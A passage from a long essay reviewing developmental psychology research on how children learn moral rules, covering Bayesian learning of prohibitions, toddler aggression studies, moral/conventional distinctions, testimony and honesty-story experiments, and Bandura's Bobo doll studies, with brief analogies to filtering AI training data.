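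None of these experiments shows that people need violations to learn a moral rule. They tested judgments about the scope of rules, some as arbitrary as a ban on ribbons, and gave every learner at least one marked violation. Outside the laboratory, adults can tell children the rule, and according to May, Nichols thinks they usually do. May adds that adults rarely spell out the exceptions to rules, such as the one for white lies, and suspects that children learn these partly from how people react. May also notes that many common wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays. A child who heard rebukes only for actions might apply the size principle correctly and still conclude that forgetting a birthday is permitted.

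### Learning a prohibition from what never happens

By the same arithmetic, a child might be able to learn a prohibition without seeing any violations. Suppose there are 20 types of act that children might do with toys. One hypothesis is that 16 are permitted and 4 are forbidden, and the other is that all 20 are permitted. Leo watches ten acts, all among the 16.

If children obey the rules and are equally likely to choose any permitted act, each act that Leo saw had a probability of 1/16 under the prohibition and 1/20 without it. Ten such acts favour the prohibition by (20/16)¹⁰, or about 9 to 1, and twenty would favour it by about 87 to 1. Leo could correct his over-generous guess about the toy loans in this way. Johnson discusses a similar proposal by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, that children predict what they will hear and treat a failed prediction as evidence against the rule behind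 it. Johnson replies that this cannot overcome Gold's theorem, which covers all learners, but accepts that it could solve the everyday problem of a guess that is too wide.

The 9 to 1 ratio depends on an assumption about what children would do if nobody stopped them. Suppose nobody at this nursery ever wants to do the four missing acts, such as burying a toy or painting it green. A third hypothesis is then that all 20 acts are permitted but only 16 ever happen. It gives each act Leo saw a probability of 1/16, the same as the prohibition does. Seeing more acts won't favor either of these two hypotheses, so Leo can't tell from absence alone whether an act is forbidden or nobody wants to do it. He needs to know something else, such as what children want. If he knows that children like biscuits, and no child touches an open tin all morning, he can reasonably suspect a rule.

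Leo must also have seen only obedient children. Under these assumptions, a single act of snatching that wasn't marked as wrong would refute the prohibition, because the hypothesis implies that such acts never happen. A real learner would allow for some disobedience, but would still have reason to treat a theft that nobody minds as evidence that theft is permitted.

Deliberate removal weakens the inference further. Suppose someone edits a film of the nursery before Leo watches it and cuts every instance of the four acts. The acts would then be missing whether or not the nursery allowed them, so the 9 to 1 odds would fall to even. If the editor cut only 90% of the instances, the odds in favour of the prohibition would be (16.4/16)¹⁰, or about 1.3 to 1.

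A learner who didn't know about the editing would still calculate 9 to 1. That would be the right answer if the editor cut only forbidden acts, but a careless editor also cuts harmless ones. The classifier that flagged a page of kindergarten worksheets, for example, would have cut them, and the learner would then have the same evidence against worksheets as against theft. The cut scenes may also have included a teacher explaining what was wrong, which would have been better evidence than the absence of the act.

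The absence of a stated rule against an act can even be evidence that the act is allowed. According to the abstract of Nichols's *Rational rules*, people learn a "principle of liberty", that whatever nobody has expressly prohibited is permitted. May reports that Nichols thinks they could learn it from the way teachers choose examples. A teacher trying to be helpful will mention the things children must not do, so they can take anything she leaves out as allowed. If nobody at a nursery ever snatches or says anything against snatching, the absence of snatching is some evidence that it is forbidden, but the absence of objections is some evidence that it is allowed. A learner whose material contained neither theft nor any mention of theft would have to weigh the same two kinds of evidence.

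### What a learner might bring to the task

Some philosophers and psychologists hold that children start out with much of the structure of morality. These moral nativists, among them Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail, draw on the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that children know more grammar than their experience could have taught them.

1. Children make fine moral distinctions at an early age, some of them by three.
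2. One such distinction separates harm that someone intends from harm that they merely foresee. In May's example, a pupil might make a classmate cry in order to create a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm knowing that the classmate will cry.
3. Adults rarely teach these distinctions. Partington and colleagues cite research on family conversations in which explicit moral instruction was rare and mostly took the form of "no!" or "don't!".
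4. So children must have inborn constraints on which moral rules they consider.

Such constraints could greatly reduce the number of examples a child needs. If Leo were born unable to consider the 12-act rule, he could learn from one rebuke for snatching what would otherwise take three or more. If he were born expecting every loan to have a limit, he would never consider "no limit" and could learn the nursery's rule by watching permitted loans.

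The third step is weaker than it looks as an argument that a rule can be learned without examples of wrongdoing. "No!" marks a particular act as wrong, so the children in those families were getting negative examples. They lacked an explanation of how far each rule extended. Gold's theorem doesn't establish the fourth step either because, as Johnson points out, it doesn't address whether a constraint is innate.

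Empiricists reply that children can learn the constraints too. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017) starts from the finding that people who see just one violation, in which someone intentionally causes an outcome, infer that the rule forbids causing it but not allowing it. It suggests that this inference comes from an *overhypothesis*, a generalisation about what rules are usually like. Someone who has learned many rules against doing things, and few against allowing them, will expect the next rule to be against doing something. The paper's three studies indicate that people can form such expectations from the violations they see.

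*Rethinking Norm Psychology* adds evidence that people use general-purpose learning to acquire norms. When adults rate faces or pieces of music and then hear that others agree with them, the brain's reward system responds, as it does to food or money. Rating faces or music is very different from judging theft, but the finding suggests that people can learn some norms without a specifically moral learning mechanism.

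The nativist can answer that these accounts assume a child already has the idea of an intention and is disposed to consider rules about intentions, which she needs in order to learn that a rule forbids intentional harm. Showing that statistical learning could produce a moral distinction also doesn't show that it does so in children. The empiricist account leaves open how much exposure to wrongdoing a child needs, because the learner in these studies builds the overhypothesis from earlier violations. A six-year-old who can learn a rule from one labelled violation may have needed many at the age of two.

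On either view, children have to learn some of the content of rules from experience. Nichols notes that first-cousin marriage is forbidden in parts of Korea and permitted in Saudi Arabia, while in parts of south India people may marry a mother's brother's child but not a mother's sister's child. A child could not be born knowing which of these rules applies where she lives.

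## What children's everyday transgressions teach them

Toddlers break rules often enough that researchers can study it by watching families at home. *Mothers’ Orientations to Infants’ Moral, Prudential, and Pragmatic Transgressions* (Dahl, 2014) reports observations of 26 families in the San Francisco Bay Area. An observer filmed each family in visits of two and a half hours when the infant was about 14, 19 and 24 months old, always with the mother and an older sibling at home. Over 72 visits (a few families missed later ones), mothers stepped in 1,861 times, or about ten times an hour. In 1,042 cases the infant was making a mess or some other nuisance, and in 699 it was doing something dangerous, such as climbing on furniture. Only 120 cases involved force against a person or a pet.

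Even so, every infant who took part in all three visits hurt someone on purpose at least once, and 82% did so without provocation or any sign of distress. "On purpose" means that the infant meant to hit, bite or kick, but not necessarily to cause pain. One mother in an earlier study described an 18-month-old who would get excited while playing and give her parents "a big whack" in the face.

Jarrett (2015), in *Most acts of aggression by toddlers are unprovoked*, summarises Dahl's later analysis of the films. Dahl found that 49% of the acts of force were unprovoked, 43% were provoked and 8% were accidental. Many of the unprovoked acts looked like exploration or bids for attention. Others were clumsy, such as hitting the dog when the infant probably meant to stroke it. Provoked force increased steadily with age, but unprovoked force rose from 0.85 acts at 14 months to 1.42 at 19 months, then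 fell to 1.27 at 24 months. Dahl describes these figures as hourly rates in the dissertation, but they must be rates per visit, because the infants used force of any kind only 172 times in 180 hours.

These figures count against one version of the view that children are born with an aversion to harming others. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who holds that view partly because of experiments on which characters infants prefer, interprets infants' hitting as retaliation, but about half of it was not retaliation. Dahl and Martinez, in *Theoretical Implications of a Joint Look at Early Prosocial and Aggressive Tendencies*, don't conclude that infants are nasty. Helping and hitting both increase during the first two years, and in the second year the infants who help more do not hit less. The most likely explanation is that concern for other people's welfare does not yet guide either behaviour. By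 about their third birthday, children judge hitting to be wrong and give the victim's welfare as a reason. The reactions that hitting provokes are an obvious possible cause of this change.

### What mothers do when infants hurt someone

A child who falls off a sofa learns from the pain that falling hurts, but a child who hits his sister feels no pain himself, so he depends on other people to learn what is wrong with hitting. This was one reason Dahl (2016), in *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, expected mothers to be especially firm about harm to others. Another was that such harm is hard to prevent. Parents can put a gate across the stairs, but they can't keep a toddler away from everyone he might bite. In 33% of the harm cases, the infant had already done the act at least once before the mother reacted, compared with 7% of the dangerous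 cases and 10% of the inconvenient ones.

The films bore out the prediction:

| Reaction | Harm to others | Danger to the infant | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that were direct ("Don't hit") rather than suggestions | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Interventions in which the mother used physical restraint | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Situations in which she distracted the infant | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Situations in which she compromised or gave in | 3% | 7% | 10% |
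| Situations in which the infant complied at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

Mothers were firmer about hitting than about dangers to the infants themselves, even though those dangers were more serious on average. This means they were not simply responding to how badly someone might get hurt. They were also less willing to comfort an infant who became upset, softening the intervention in only 8% of the harm cases, compared with 51% of the inconvenient cases.

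An infant could therefore learn from its mother's manner that hitting is a special kind of offence before it understood her reasons. Dahl takes the higher compliance as a sign that infants do notice the difference. This evidence is weak because some orders are easier to obey than others. A slap is over in a second, whereas leaving the kitchen cupboard alone means giving up something interesting.

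The marking was also less consistent than the table suggests. The mother did not intervene on 78 of the 172 occasions when an infant actually used force, sometimes because she was in another room, though the victim may still have protested.

Dahl cautions that these were mostly well-educated American families. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, by contrast, lived with Inuit families who rarely corrected very young children explicitly. It would be useful to know whether those children took longer to see hitting as wrong. If they didn't, frequent firm commands are only one of several ways to teach it. Dahl's sample was also too small to show whether infants whose mothers treated hitting more distinctively learned the difference sooner.

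### Victims and teachers in the nursery

Older children also break other kinds of rules, and learn that these differ. An act can be wrong because it hurts or cheats someone, or only because a rule forbids it, as with wearing pyjamas to school. This is the moral/conventional distinction. *Social domain theory*, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed from the 1970s, holds that children learn the two kinds of rule through different kinds of experience.

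The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that Turiel tested which kind of rule a child had in mind by asking whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another school or country. By their fourth birthday, and often earlier, most children say that hitting would still be wrong, but that calling the teacher by her first name would be fine if she allowed it. Earlier theorists, including Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, had thought that young children saw all rules alike, as commands from adults. Turiel's test measures children's judgments and reasons, not their conduct, so a child who passes it may still hit others.

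Nucci and Turiel (1976), in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, looked for the experiences behind this distinction. They observed three- to five-year-olds in ten Californian preschools, visiting each for two 90-minute periods. One researcher recorded each breach and how people responded, while another interviewed a child who had seen it. Their first results covered four schools and 98 breaches, 48 of them moral and 50 conventional.

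Children responded to 82.5% of the moral breaches, and the responder was almost always the victim. Two-thirds of these responses were emotional, such as crying or an angry command, and about a third were physical, such as hitting back. When adults responded, they usually talked about the injury or loss, or encouraged the victim to tell the offender how it felt. They gave a bare command in only 15% of cases. Conventional breaches, such as skipping rope indoors, drew responses only from adults in all but four cases, and the adults mostly used commands and requests. In three of those four cases, the child who spoke up was copying an adult.

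Nucci and Turiel (1978) published the finished study of all ten schools under the same title. The basic contrast remained, although children and adults responded to moral breaches equally often in the full study. In 83% of cases, the child witnesses agreed with the researchers about which kind of breach they had seen.

The contrast comes partly from how the researchers sorted the breaches. They counted an act as moral if it injured someone or deprived them of something, so every moral breach had a victim who might complain. But the theory holds that children learn from these complaints. If Leo snatches a truck, both Ben and the teacher object, while if he skips indoors, only the teacher does. This gives him a way to tell the two kinds of rule apart even if the teacher uses the same tone for both.

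On average, teachers reacted about as strongly to moral breaches (1.42) as to conventional ones (1.45). Nucci and Turiel concluded that children could not be using the intensity of adults' reactions to tell the two apart. The mothers Dahl studied, by contrast, were noticeably firmer about harm. The studies don't directly conflict, because Nucci and Turiel compared hitting with breaches of convention among preschoolers, while Dahl compared it with danger and mess among infants. Perhaps adults rely on firmness when a child can't follow an explanation, and need it less once the child can understand what the victim is saying.

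### From a blow to a judgment

Turiel's own example is a child who pushes another off a swing and hits him. If Leo does this to Ben, the proposed sequence runs as follows:

1. Leo pushes Ben and gets the swing.
2. Ben cries or hits back.
3. A teacher may hold Leo back and explain that Ben is hurt.
4. Leo connects Ben's crying with pain that he has felt himself.
5. He weighs his reason for pushing, compares what happened with what would have happened if he had waited, and finds the second outcome better.
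6. He concludes that people ought not to push each other off swings.

Turiel regards the third step as optional. He wrote that for a child to see that the act is wrong, "it is not necessary to be told by others that it is wrong". Leo doesn't have to be the culprit in the first step either, since Turiel says a child can work this out as an observer. If so, seeing wrongdoing depicted would work as well as committing it, at least for learning to judge.

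An experiment that Dahl describes supports the link between pain and judgment. Preschoolers saw someone perform an unfamiliar action, and an adult forbade it. Some children saw the action hurt a puppet, and others saw it make a box produce a sound. Those who saw the puppet in pain judged the action morally wrong, while the others judged it a breach of convention or not wrong at all. An adult's prohibition was evidently not enough to make an act seem morally wrong. However, the children were already preschoolers, so the experiment shows how they classify a new act but not how they first learned to care about pain.

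The fifth and sixth steps are the hardest to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how the child knows which motives are valid and why he prefers the outcome in which the victim is unharmed. Even if he prefers that outcome, it doesn't follow that people ought not to hit. Leo might think that a swing for him is worth a bruise for Ben. Turiel's account seems to need some concern for others that the child already has or gets from somewhere other than the event.

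Shaun Nichols offers one way to fill the gap. On his account, children learn most rules from parents and other people, including the rule against hitting, but they treat that rule as special because suffering upsets them. A child would then need both the rule and the feeling, and could acquire both without anyone being hit. The account also predicts that people will treat harmless acts as more than conventional wrongs if the acts arouse strong feelings. Studies by Berniūnas and colleagues found something like this. Many participants judged acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag to be wrong whatever the local rules, while saying that these acts harmed nobody.

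Evidence from India raises a different problem for the idea that children learn morality from victims. In the temple town of Bhubaneswar, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues found that orthodox Hindus considered it a serious wrong for a widow to eat fish regularly. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these Hindus did see harm in it. They believed that fish would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite, and that if she then had sex she would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. This reply reasonably defends the idea that morality is about harm, but it weakens the idea that children discover harm by watching. A child could see a widow eat fish every day and not learn what was supposed to be wrong with it unless somebody explained.

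### How much the explanation matters

The psychologist Martin Hoffman gave adults a larger part in moral development than Turiel did. He used *induction* to mean discipline in which a parent points out how the victim feels and makes clear that the child caused it. In his account, the child's attention shifts from what he wanted to the person he hurt, and he feels some of that person's distress. Because he knows he caused it, the distress turns into guilt. After many such episodes, the child begins to feel guilty at the thought of hurting someone, even when no parent is present. Shouting and threats work less well because they make the child think about what will happen to him, though Hoffman accepted that a parent may need some firmness to get a child to listen.

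Social domain theorists also value explanations, so the two accounts often lead to the same advice for parents. They differ over a child whose parents and teachers say nothing. Turiel would expect the child still to judge that hitting is wrong whatever the rules say, because the child would still see victims cry. Hoffman would expect the child to feel less guilt and hit more. One of the first four schools that Nucci and Turiel observed, a Montessori preschool, came close to providing a test because its teachers did not respond to moral breaches, but the preliminary results do not compare its children's judgments or behaviour with those of children at the other schools.

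The accounts also differ on how much it matters who did the pushing. A witness can feel sorry for Ben, but only Leo can feel guilty about pushing him. If guilt is what later restrains a child, then children learn something from their own wrongdoing that they cannot easily learn from stories or other children's quarrels. They might also learn it from causing harm by accident, such as knocking over a sister's tower.

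In Essler and Paulus's *Caregivers' Everyday Moral Reasoning Predicts Young Children's Aggressive, Prosocial, and Moral Development*, 220 mothers of children aged 5 to 46 months described, on nine consecutive evenings, a moral transgression by their child, how they had reacted and what the child did next. Children whose mothers reasoned with them were more likely to judge their own act negatively, while those whose mothers mainly reprimanded or restrained them were more likely to become distressed or angry. Mothers who reasoned more had children who, five months later, shared and comforted others more and were less aggressive.

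This fits Hoffman's expectations about conduct, but there are other explanations. Calm children are easier to reason with, so a child's temperament could produce both the mother's reasoning and the later good behaviour. The mothers also reported both their own reasoning and their children's behaviour, and a mother who values discussion may remember more sharing. The result also doesn't distinguish between Hoffman's account and Turiel's. Essler and Paulus count suggesting what else the child could have done, such as asking for the toy, as reasoning, so a child might hit less simply because he has learned another way to get a turn.

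Their findings also fit poorly with how the mothers in Dahl's research responded when an infant hurt someone. Those mothers favoured direct commands and physical restraint, which are closer to the reactions that preceded anger than to those that preceded sharing. The children's age may explain the difference. Dahl points out that a one-year-old may not be able to tell "you hurt your sister" from "you spilled milk all over the table". Explanations can hardly be all that teaches children who understand so little of them.

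### Hurting and being hurt

A child with a brother or sister can both harm and be harmed in the same afternoon. When mothers intervened over harm in Dahl's films, the target was a sibling in 43% of cases, slightly more often than a parent. Toddlers also quarrel with other toddlers, mostly over property. Hay, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, cite combined observations of 323 toddlers, of whom over 70% tugged at another child's toy at least once and half hit or pushed another child. The average rates were 3.3 tugs and 1.6 hits or pushes an hour.

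The psychologist Judy Dunn spent years observing children's quarrels at home. In 1985, she and Penny Munn found that children between 16 and 24 months old already understood what their mothers prohibited, according to *The emergence of moral foundations in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Dunn also described toddlers who teased an older sibling by taking away a favourite comfort object. To do that, a toddler has to know what will upset that sibling. So quarrelling may well teach children to recognise what hurts, but they can use this knowledge to hurt as well as to comfort. Which they come to do more often must depend on something else, perhaps on how the sibling and the parents respond.

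Children may attend most closely to wrongs against themselves. Ramezani and colleagues searched recordings of ordinary conversation between children aged one to six and their caretakers for moral language. The caretakers talked more about fairness, and the children talked more about cheating. This evidence is only suggestive, because the people who labelled the sentences often disagreed about which were moral.

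In a 2005 study, Cecilia Wainryb, Beverly Brehl and Sonia Matwin asked 112 children and adolescents, from preschool to tenth grade, to describe a time when another child had hurt them and a time when they had hurt another child. As victims, the children told fairly coherent stories about their own experience, and most condemned what the other child had done. As culprits, the same children told less orderly stories that moved back and forth between what they had wanted and how the other child had felt. They also judged the act less harshly, and their judgments were often mixed.

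If these stories reflect what the children learned from the events, the two roles teach different things. Being hurt teaches a child how the act feels to the victim. Hurting someone teaches a child that a person can do harm while pursuing an aim that seemed reasonable at the time, which is close to the self-knowledge Adam and Eve may have gained from the fruit. It also gives the child practice in making excuses. But the children chose which events to describe, and they may have picked milder ones when they were at fault or told the stories in a way that made them look better. The differences may therefore reflect how people talk about blame as much as what the children learned.

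All the children in these studies had hurt others or seen others get hurt. Researchers could compare mothers who explained with mothers who commanded, but they had no group of children who lacked this experience. The studies can therefore show how children learn from the wrongdoing around them, but not whether they need it. Other experiences might have taught them enough. Mothers in Dahl's films intervened over physical danger about four times as often as the infants used force on anyone, so a toddler who had never encountered violence would still know pain from bumps and falls, and a parent could explain that a slap feels similar.

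## Experiments on stories, testimony and imitation in children

Experimenters can choose which children hear about a wrong and which hear about something else, then compare the two groups. But the existing experiments add only a little exposure, such as a ten-minute scene or one short picture book, to whatever each child has already encountered at home.

### Infants and the climber on the hill

If babies could tell good conduct from bad before they had much experience of either, children might need little exposure to wrongdoing. In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom seemed to find this ability. They showed six- and ten-month-olds a wooden shape with eyes that kept trying and failing to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from behind, and another pushed it back down. When offered both characters, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the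 helper.

Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the climber bounced when it got to the top, and that babies may simply like bouncing. In one of their versions the climber bounced at the bottom instead, and most babies chose the hinderer.

A consortium called ManyBabies later repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories, with about twenty times as many infants. About half the infants chose the helper, which is what chance would produce. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, the paper reporting the results, concludes that the preference in this set-up is weaker than researchers had estimated, develops later or does not exist.

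The replication used only the hill scene. Researchers have reported similar preferences with other scenes, such as a puppet struggling to open a box, and those findings could still be right. But many of them come from samples about as small as the original study's, so they are a weak basis for a theory of how children learn.

Even if the 2007 result had held up, it would have supported less than people often took from it. A baby can reach for one wooden shape over another out of preference, without judging that anyone acted wrongly. The babies had also just watched the hindering, so the result would have shown that infants respond to depicted wrongdoing without being told it is wrong, but not that they know about wrongdoing without being exposed to it.

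### Condemning an act on an adult's word

Older children can learn from what people tell them. Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017), in *The Impact of Testimony on Children’s Moralization of Novel Actions*, used acts that no child could have heard anyone condemn. They showed 120 seven-year-olds from the Boston area 12 pictures of aliens doing things like covering their heads with sticks or sprinkling blue water into a big puddle. No picture showed a victim. The children said whether each act was "wrong" or "OK".

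The researchers randomly divided the children into four groups of 30. The first group heard only a neutral description of each act. The second also heard that the act was disgusting and gross, and the third that it was angering and irritating. The fourth heard the neutral description in a room that smelled of fart spray, because some psychologists think that merely feeling disgusted leads people to condemn things.

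Hearing that an act was disgusting or angering roughly tripled the odds that a child would call it wrong. Children in the two groups that heard these descriptions condemned about 4.5 of the 12 acts on average, compared with about 3.4 in the other two groups. The smell had no clear effect. A bad feeling apparently has little effect on children's judgments unless something connects it to the act, as the adult's words did here.

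In a second experiment, 30 more children heard reasons, such as that an act hurt others or was unfair. They condemned about 7 of the 12 acts, and whether the reason suited the act made no clear difference. Children accepted odd claims, such as that aliens hurt others by painting their own faces white, about as readily as the more sensible claim that blocking a river stops others from getting what they need.

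Twenty-eight of the children came back about three months later. A new experimenter showed them the pictures without comment, and they condemned about 4.4 of the 12 on average. They still condemned more than the group in the first experiment that had heard only neutral descriptions, though Rottman and colleagues advise caution because the two groups were separate samples.

These results count against the idea that children have to witness a wrong to condemn that kind of act. In Turiel's account, a child infers from the victim's tears that pushing is wrong. The children in these experiments saw no victim cry, yet a sentence or two from a stranger was enough to change some of their judgments.

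The children were still exposed to wrongdoing in the broad sense, because the adult's words turned each act into a negative example. Similarly, a child who is told about thieves but never sees a theft is still exposed to wrongdoing in another form. Rottman and colleagues did not test whether children learn as readily from a rule that an adult announces before anyone has broken it. Their participants had also been through seven years of scoldings and quarrels, so they already knew what "wrong" meant and only had to apply it to new acts, such as the one involving blue water.

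The experiment measured children's judgments, and it is doubtful that those judgments were correct. Children who condemn harmless acts on a stranger's word will learn bad rules as easily as good ones. Their reasons were not much better. In the first experiment, about half the explanations for "wrong" verdicts mentioned harm to others or unfairness, whatever the children had heard, and hardly any mentioned disgust or anger. In the second, children often repeated the reasons they had heard. Three months later they still held some of the verdicts, but their explanations no longer matched those reasons.

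It is also unclear whether the children thought the acts morally wrong or merely against the aliens' rules. Rottman and colleagues took the talk of harm as a sign that the children thought the acts morally wrong, but they did not ask whether the acts would still be wrong if the aliens allowed them. In the puppet experiment that Dahl describes, when an adult prohibited an act that caused no visible pain, children treated it as a breach of convention or as fine. Perhaps adults can easily persuade children that an act is wrong, but find it harder to persuade them that it would still be wrong if the rules allowed it.

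Some younger children can consider a harm they have only heard about when they judge a mistake. In *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* (Fedra and Schmidt, 2018), 24 German preschoolers, about five years old on average, watched a toy elephant misname an object, for example by calling a spoon a cat. In one condition, an adult had warned that a mistake would make a toy owl lose her gems. In the other, a mistake would only send a ball of paper into a box. On a scale from 1 (very good) to 4 (very bad), the children gave the harmful mistake an average of 3.29 and the harmless one 2.54. But only 8 of the 24 rated the harmful mistake worse, and all the children had watched the owl lose some stickers in a practice round.

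Adults can also improve children's decisions without giving a verdict. Li (2022), in *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action*, had children aged four to five and a half work with a puppet to decide how to divide things between story characters. The puppet agreed or disagreed with the child's idea, and either asked for a reason or didn't. Disagreement and requests for reasons both led to fairer decisions. Mill thought that an invented opponent could partly replace a real one, and the puppet seems to have done so for these children.

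### Punished liars and a boy who confesses

Parents often use stories to warn children against lying. *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) tested whether such stories change children's behavior. The participants were 268 children aged three to seven from two Canadian cities.

1. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed what toys were on it from the sounds they made.
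2. The experimenter put out a toy whose sound gave no clue, told the child not to peek and left the room for a minute. Hidden cameras recorded that 198 children peeked.
3. She came back, covered the toy and read the child a story.
4. She asked whether it was OK to lie, asked the child to tell the truth and then asked whether the child had peeked.

Three of the stories were about honesty, and the fourth, *The Tortoise and the Hare*, served as a comparison. Lee and colleagues then gave 60 more children a version of the George Washington story with a different ending.

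| Story | What happens in it | Lying by children who had peeked |
|---|---|---|
| *The Tortoise and the Hare* | Nothing to do with lying | Comparison group |
| *Pinocchio* | His nose grows each time he lies | No significant change |
| *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* | Nobody believes him when a wolf comes, and it eats him | No significant change |
| *George Washington and the Cherry Tree* | He admits to cutting down the tree, and his father praises his honesty | Fell by about 18% |
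| Altered Washington story | He denies it, and his father finds out and takes away his axe | No significant change |

Lee and colleagues had expected all three classic stories to promote honesty. They concluded that praising honesty may be more effective than stressing what is bad about lying. This fits their results, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because they compared each version of the Washington story with *The Tortoise and the Hare* and did not report a direct comparison between the two versions. One version's result can be significant and the other's not, even when the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

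The experimenter's instructions also varied. She asked children who had heard about Pinocchio or the shepherd boy not to be like him, and children who had heard the classic Washington story to be like George. Lee and colleagues say that they changed only the story for the altered Washington version. If so, she asked those children to be like a boy who had just lied to his father and then immediately asked them to tell the truth, which may have confused some of them.

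The successful story does contain wrongdoing. George has cut down a tree he should have left alone, which puts him in much the same position as a child who has just peeked. His story differs from the others in that he confesses. In McGill University's *Stories that motivate children to be honest*, Victoria Talwar, one of the researchers, attributes the story's success partly to its "demonstrating the behaviour itself". On this view, children already knew that lying was bad but lacked an example of what to do instead.

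But the two Washington stories differ in both George's conduct and his father's reaction. A child might learn from the classic version how to confess, or only that confessing is safe. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling a story in which George confesses and loses his axe anyway. If children still lied less after hearing it, George's example would explain the effect, and if they didn't, the father's praise probably would. Another version could have George tell an awkward truth without having done anything wrong, to test whether the wrongdoing in the classic version contributes to the effect. The same uncertainty would affect any attempt to improve an AI model with stories in which an AI behaves well and everything turns out fine.

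### Copying an adult who attacks a doll

Depictions of wrongdoing can also show children how to do it. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) studied 72 children at Stanford University's nursery school, aged from just over three to almost six. A third saw an adult attack Bobo, a five-foot inflatable doll. The adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit it with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room, saying things like "Sock him in the nose". Another third saw an adult play quietly with construction toys, and the rest saw no adult.

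The experimenter then annoyed every child by offering attractive toys and taking them away after about two minutes. Finally, each child spent 20 minutes in a room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns and peaceful toys such as crayons and a tea set.

All but two of the 24 children who had seen the attack reproduced its unusual moves, while the other children rarely did anything similar. About a third of the 24 also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella". They had clearly learned what they saw, but whether it made them more aggressive in general is less certain. They did not punch the doll in the ordinary way or play aggressively with the guns significantly more than the other children. They hit other objects with the mallet more often than children who had seen no adult (an average of 20.0 against 13.3), but that difference could have been due to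 chance.

The calm adult may also have had an effect. Girls who had watched someone play quietly hit things with the mallet 0.5 times on average, compared with 13.1 for girls who had seen nobody. This looks like another case of an example of better behaviour helping. But each group had only 12 girls, and on most measures only the calm man, not the calm woman, made a difference. Bandura and colleagues warned that such comparisons of subgroups can pick up chance differences.

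Children also behaved more aggressively after watching filmed attacks. According to Themantic Education, a later experiment recorded an average of 83 aggressive acts after a live attack, 92 after a filmed one and 99 after a cartoon, compared with 54 for children who had seen none of these. The totals include copied acts, so they don't measure how much other aggression increased.

In 1965 Bandura published a version of the experiment that tested the effect of marking the attack as good or bad. He showed 66 children from the same nursery school a film of an attack on the doll, with one of three endings. According to a textbook from Texas Wesleyan University, in one ending another adult called the attacker a "strong champion" and gave out sweets and soft drinks. In another, that adult scolded the attacker for being a "big bully". In the third, nothing happened to the attacker.

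When the children could play freely, those who had seen the scolding copied the attack less than the others. Bandura then offered all the children stickers and juice for every move they could reproduce. According to UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, all three groups did equally well. The scolding had discouraged the children who saw it from performing the attack, but they had learned it as thoroughly as the others.

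This matters more for wrongs that require know-how than for punching, which any three-year-old can already do. A film in which the police catch a burglar may put a teenager off burglary, but it also shows how the burglar opened the window, and a large enough reward might lead the teenager to use that knowledge. Children who saw the ending without consequences also imitated the attack. They seem to have taken the lack of response as permission, much as Nichols's principle of liberty would predict.

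Bandura's experiments have drawn a lot of criticism, and Dillon and Dillon note that some of it concerns ethics. The most serious problem for the question of moral competence is that nobody got hurt. A Bobo doll is a toy meant for hitting. Children who see an adult hit an unfamiliar toy may reasonably assume that this is how to play with it, so copying the adult is little evidence of whether they would hit a person. In the 1961 experiment, the experimenter also sat in the corner doing paperwork during the test and did not object. Nobody tested whether the children thought the attack was wrong.

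The measurements also have problems. In the 1961 study, the man who had played the male model scored all 72 sessions. He didn't officially know which group most children belonged to, but he could usually recognise those who had seen an attack because they copied it. A second observer scored half the sessions and agreed closely with him, but could have recognised these children in the same way. The experimenter had also annoyed every child beforehand, so the results don't show how children would behave if they hadn't been annoyed.

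### Why punishment seemed to work for hitting but not for lying

Bandura wrote in *Social Learning Theory* that people can acquire inhibitions by seeing others punished. The stories about punished liars seem to contradict this, since they did not make children more honest, but the two experiments used different comparisons. Bandura compared an attacker who was scolded with one who went unpunished, while Lee and colleagues compared a story about a punished liar with a story that contained no lie.

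Depicting a wrong may encourage children a little, and punishing the wrongdoer may only cancel that encouragement. A story with punishment would then have a better effect than one without it, but no better effect than an unrelated story about a tortoise. Both sets of results fit this hypothesis, but they don't confirm it, because the 1965 experiment had no group of children who watched a film without violence. If it is right, marking a wrong can prevent harm without doing any positive good, at least to conduct. Even in the altered story, the mark included an explanation, since George's father told him he was disappointed because George had lied.

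The children also faced different choices. A child loses nothing by leaving a doll alone, but a child who has peeked must either lie or admit it, and a story about an angry father may make both options look dangerous.

### From minutes to years

Temperament may explain why children whose mothers reason with them behave better, but it is unlikely to explain the results of Rottman and colleagues, who assigned children to groups at random. Random assignment doesn't show how long an effect lasts, though. Lee and colleagues asked about peeking straight after the story, and the children in the 1961 experiment were tested soon after watching the adult. Even in the study with the three-month delay, the number of "wrong" verdicts fell by more than a third.

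These experiments could underestimate the influence of stories and testimony, because at home a child may hear many times that lying is wrong, and from people she loves rather than an unfamiliar experimenter. They could also overestimate it, because later stories about honesty may have less effect than the first, and friends who lie and get away with it may undo whatever effect remains.

The experiments also did not compare the same children's moral judgments with their conduct. They do not show whether the children who condemned sprinkling blue water would have refused to do it for a sticker, or whether those who admitted peeking to a friendly stranger would have admitted breaking a vase to their mothers. Researchers could test both fairly easily. They could not ethically expose children to severe wrongdoing for years, so what is known about the effects of such exposure comes from children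 who encountered violence or abuse in their own lives.

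## Children who grow up with abuse or violence

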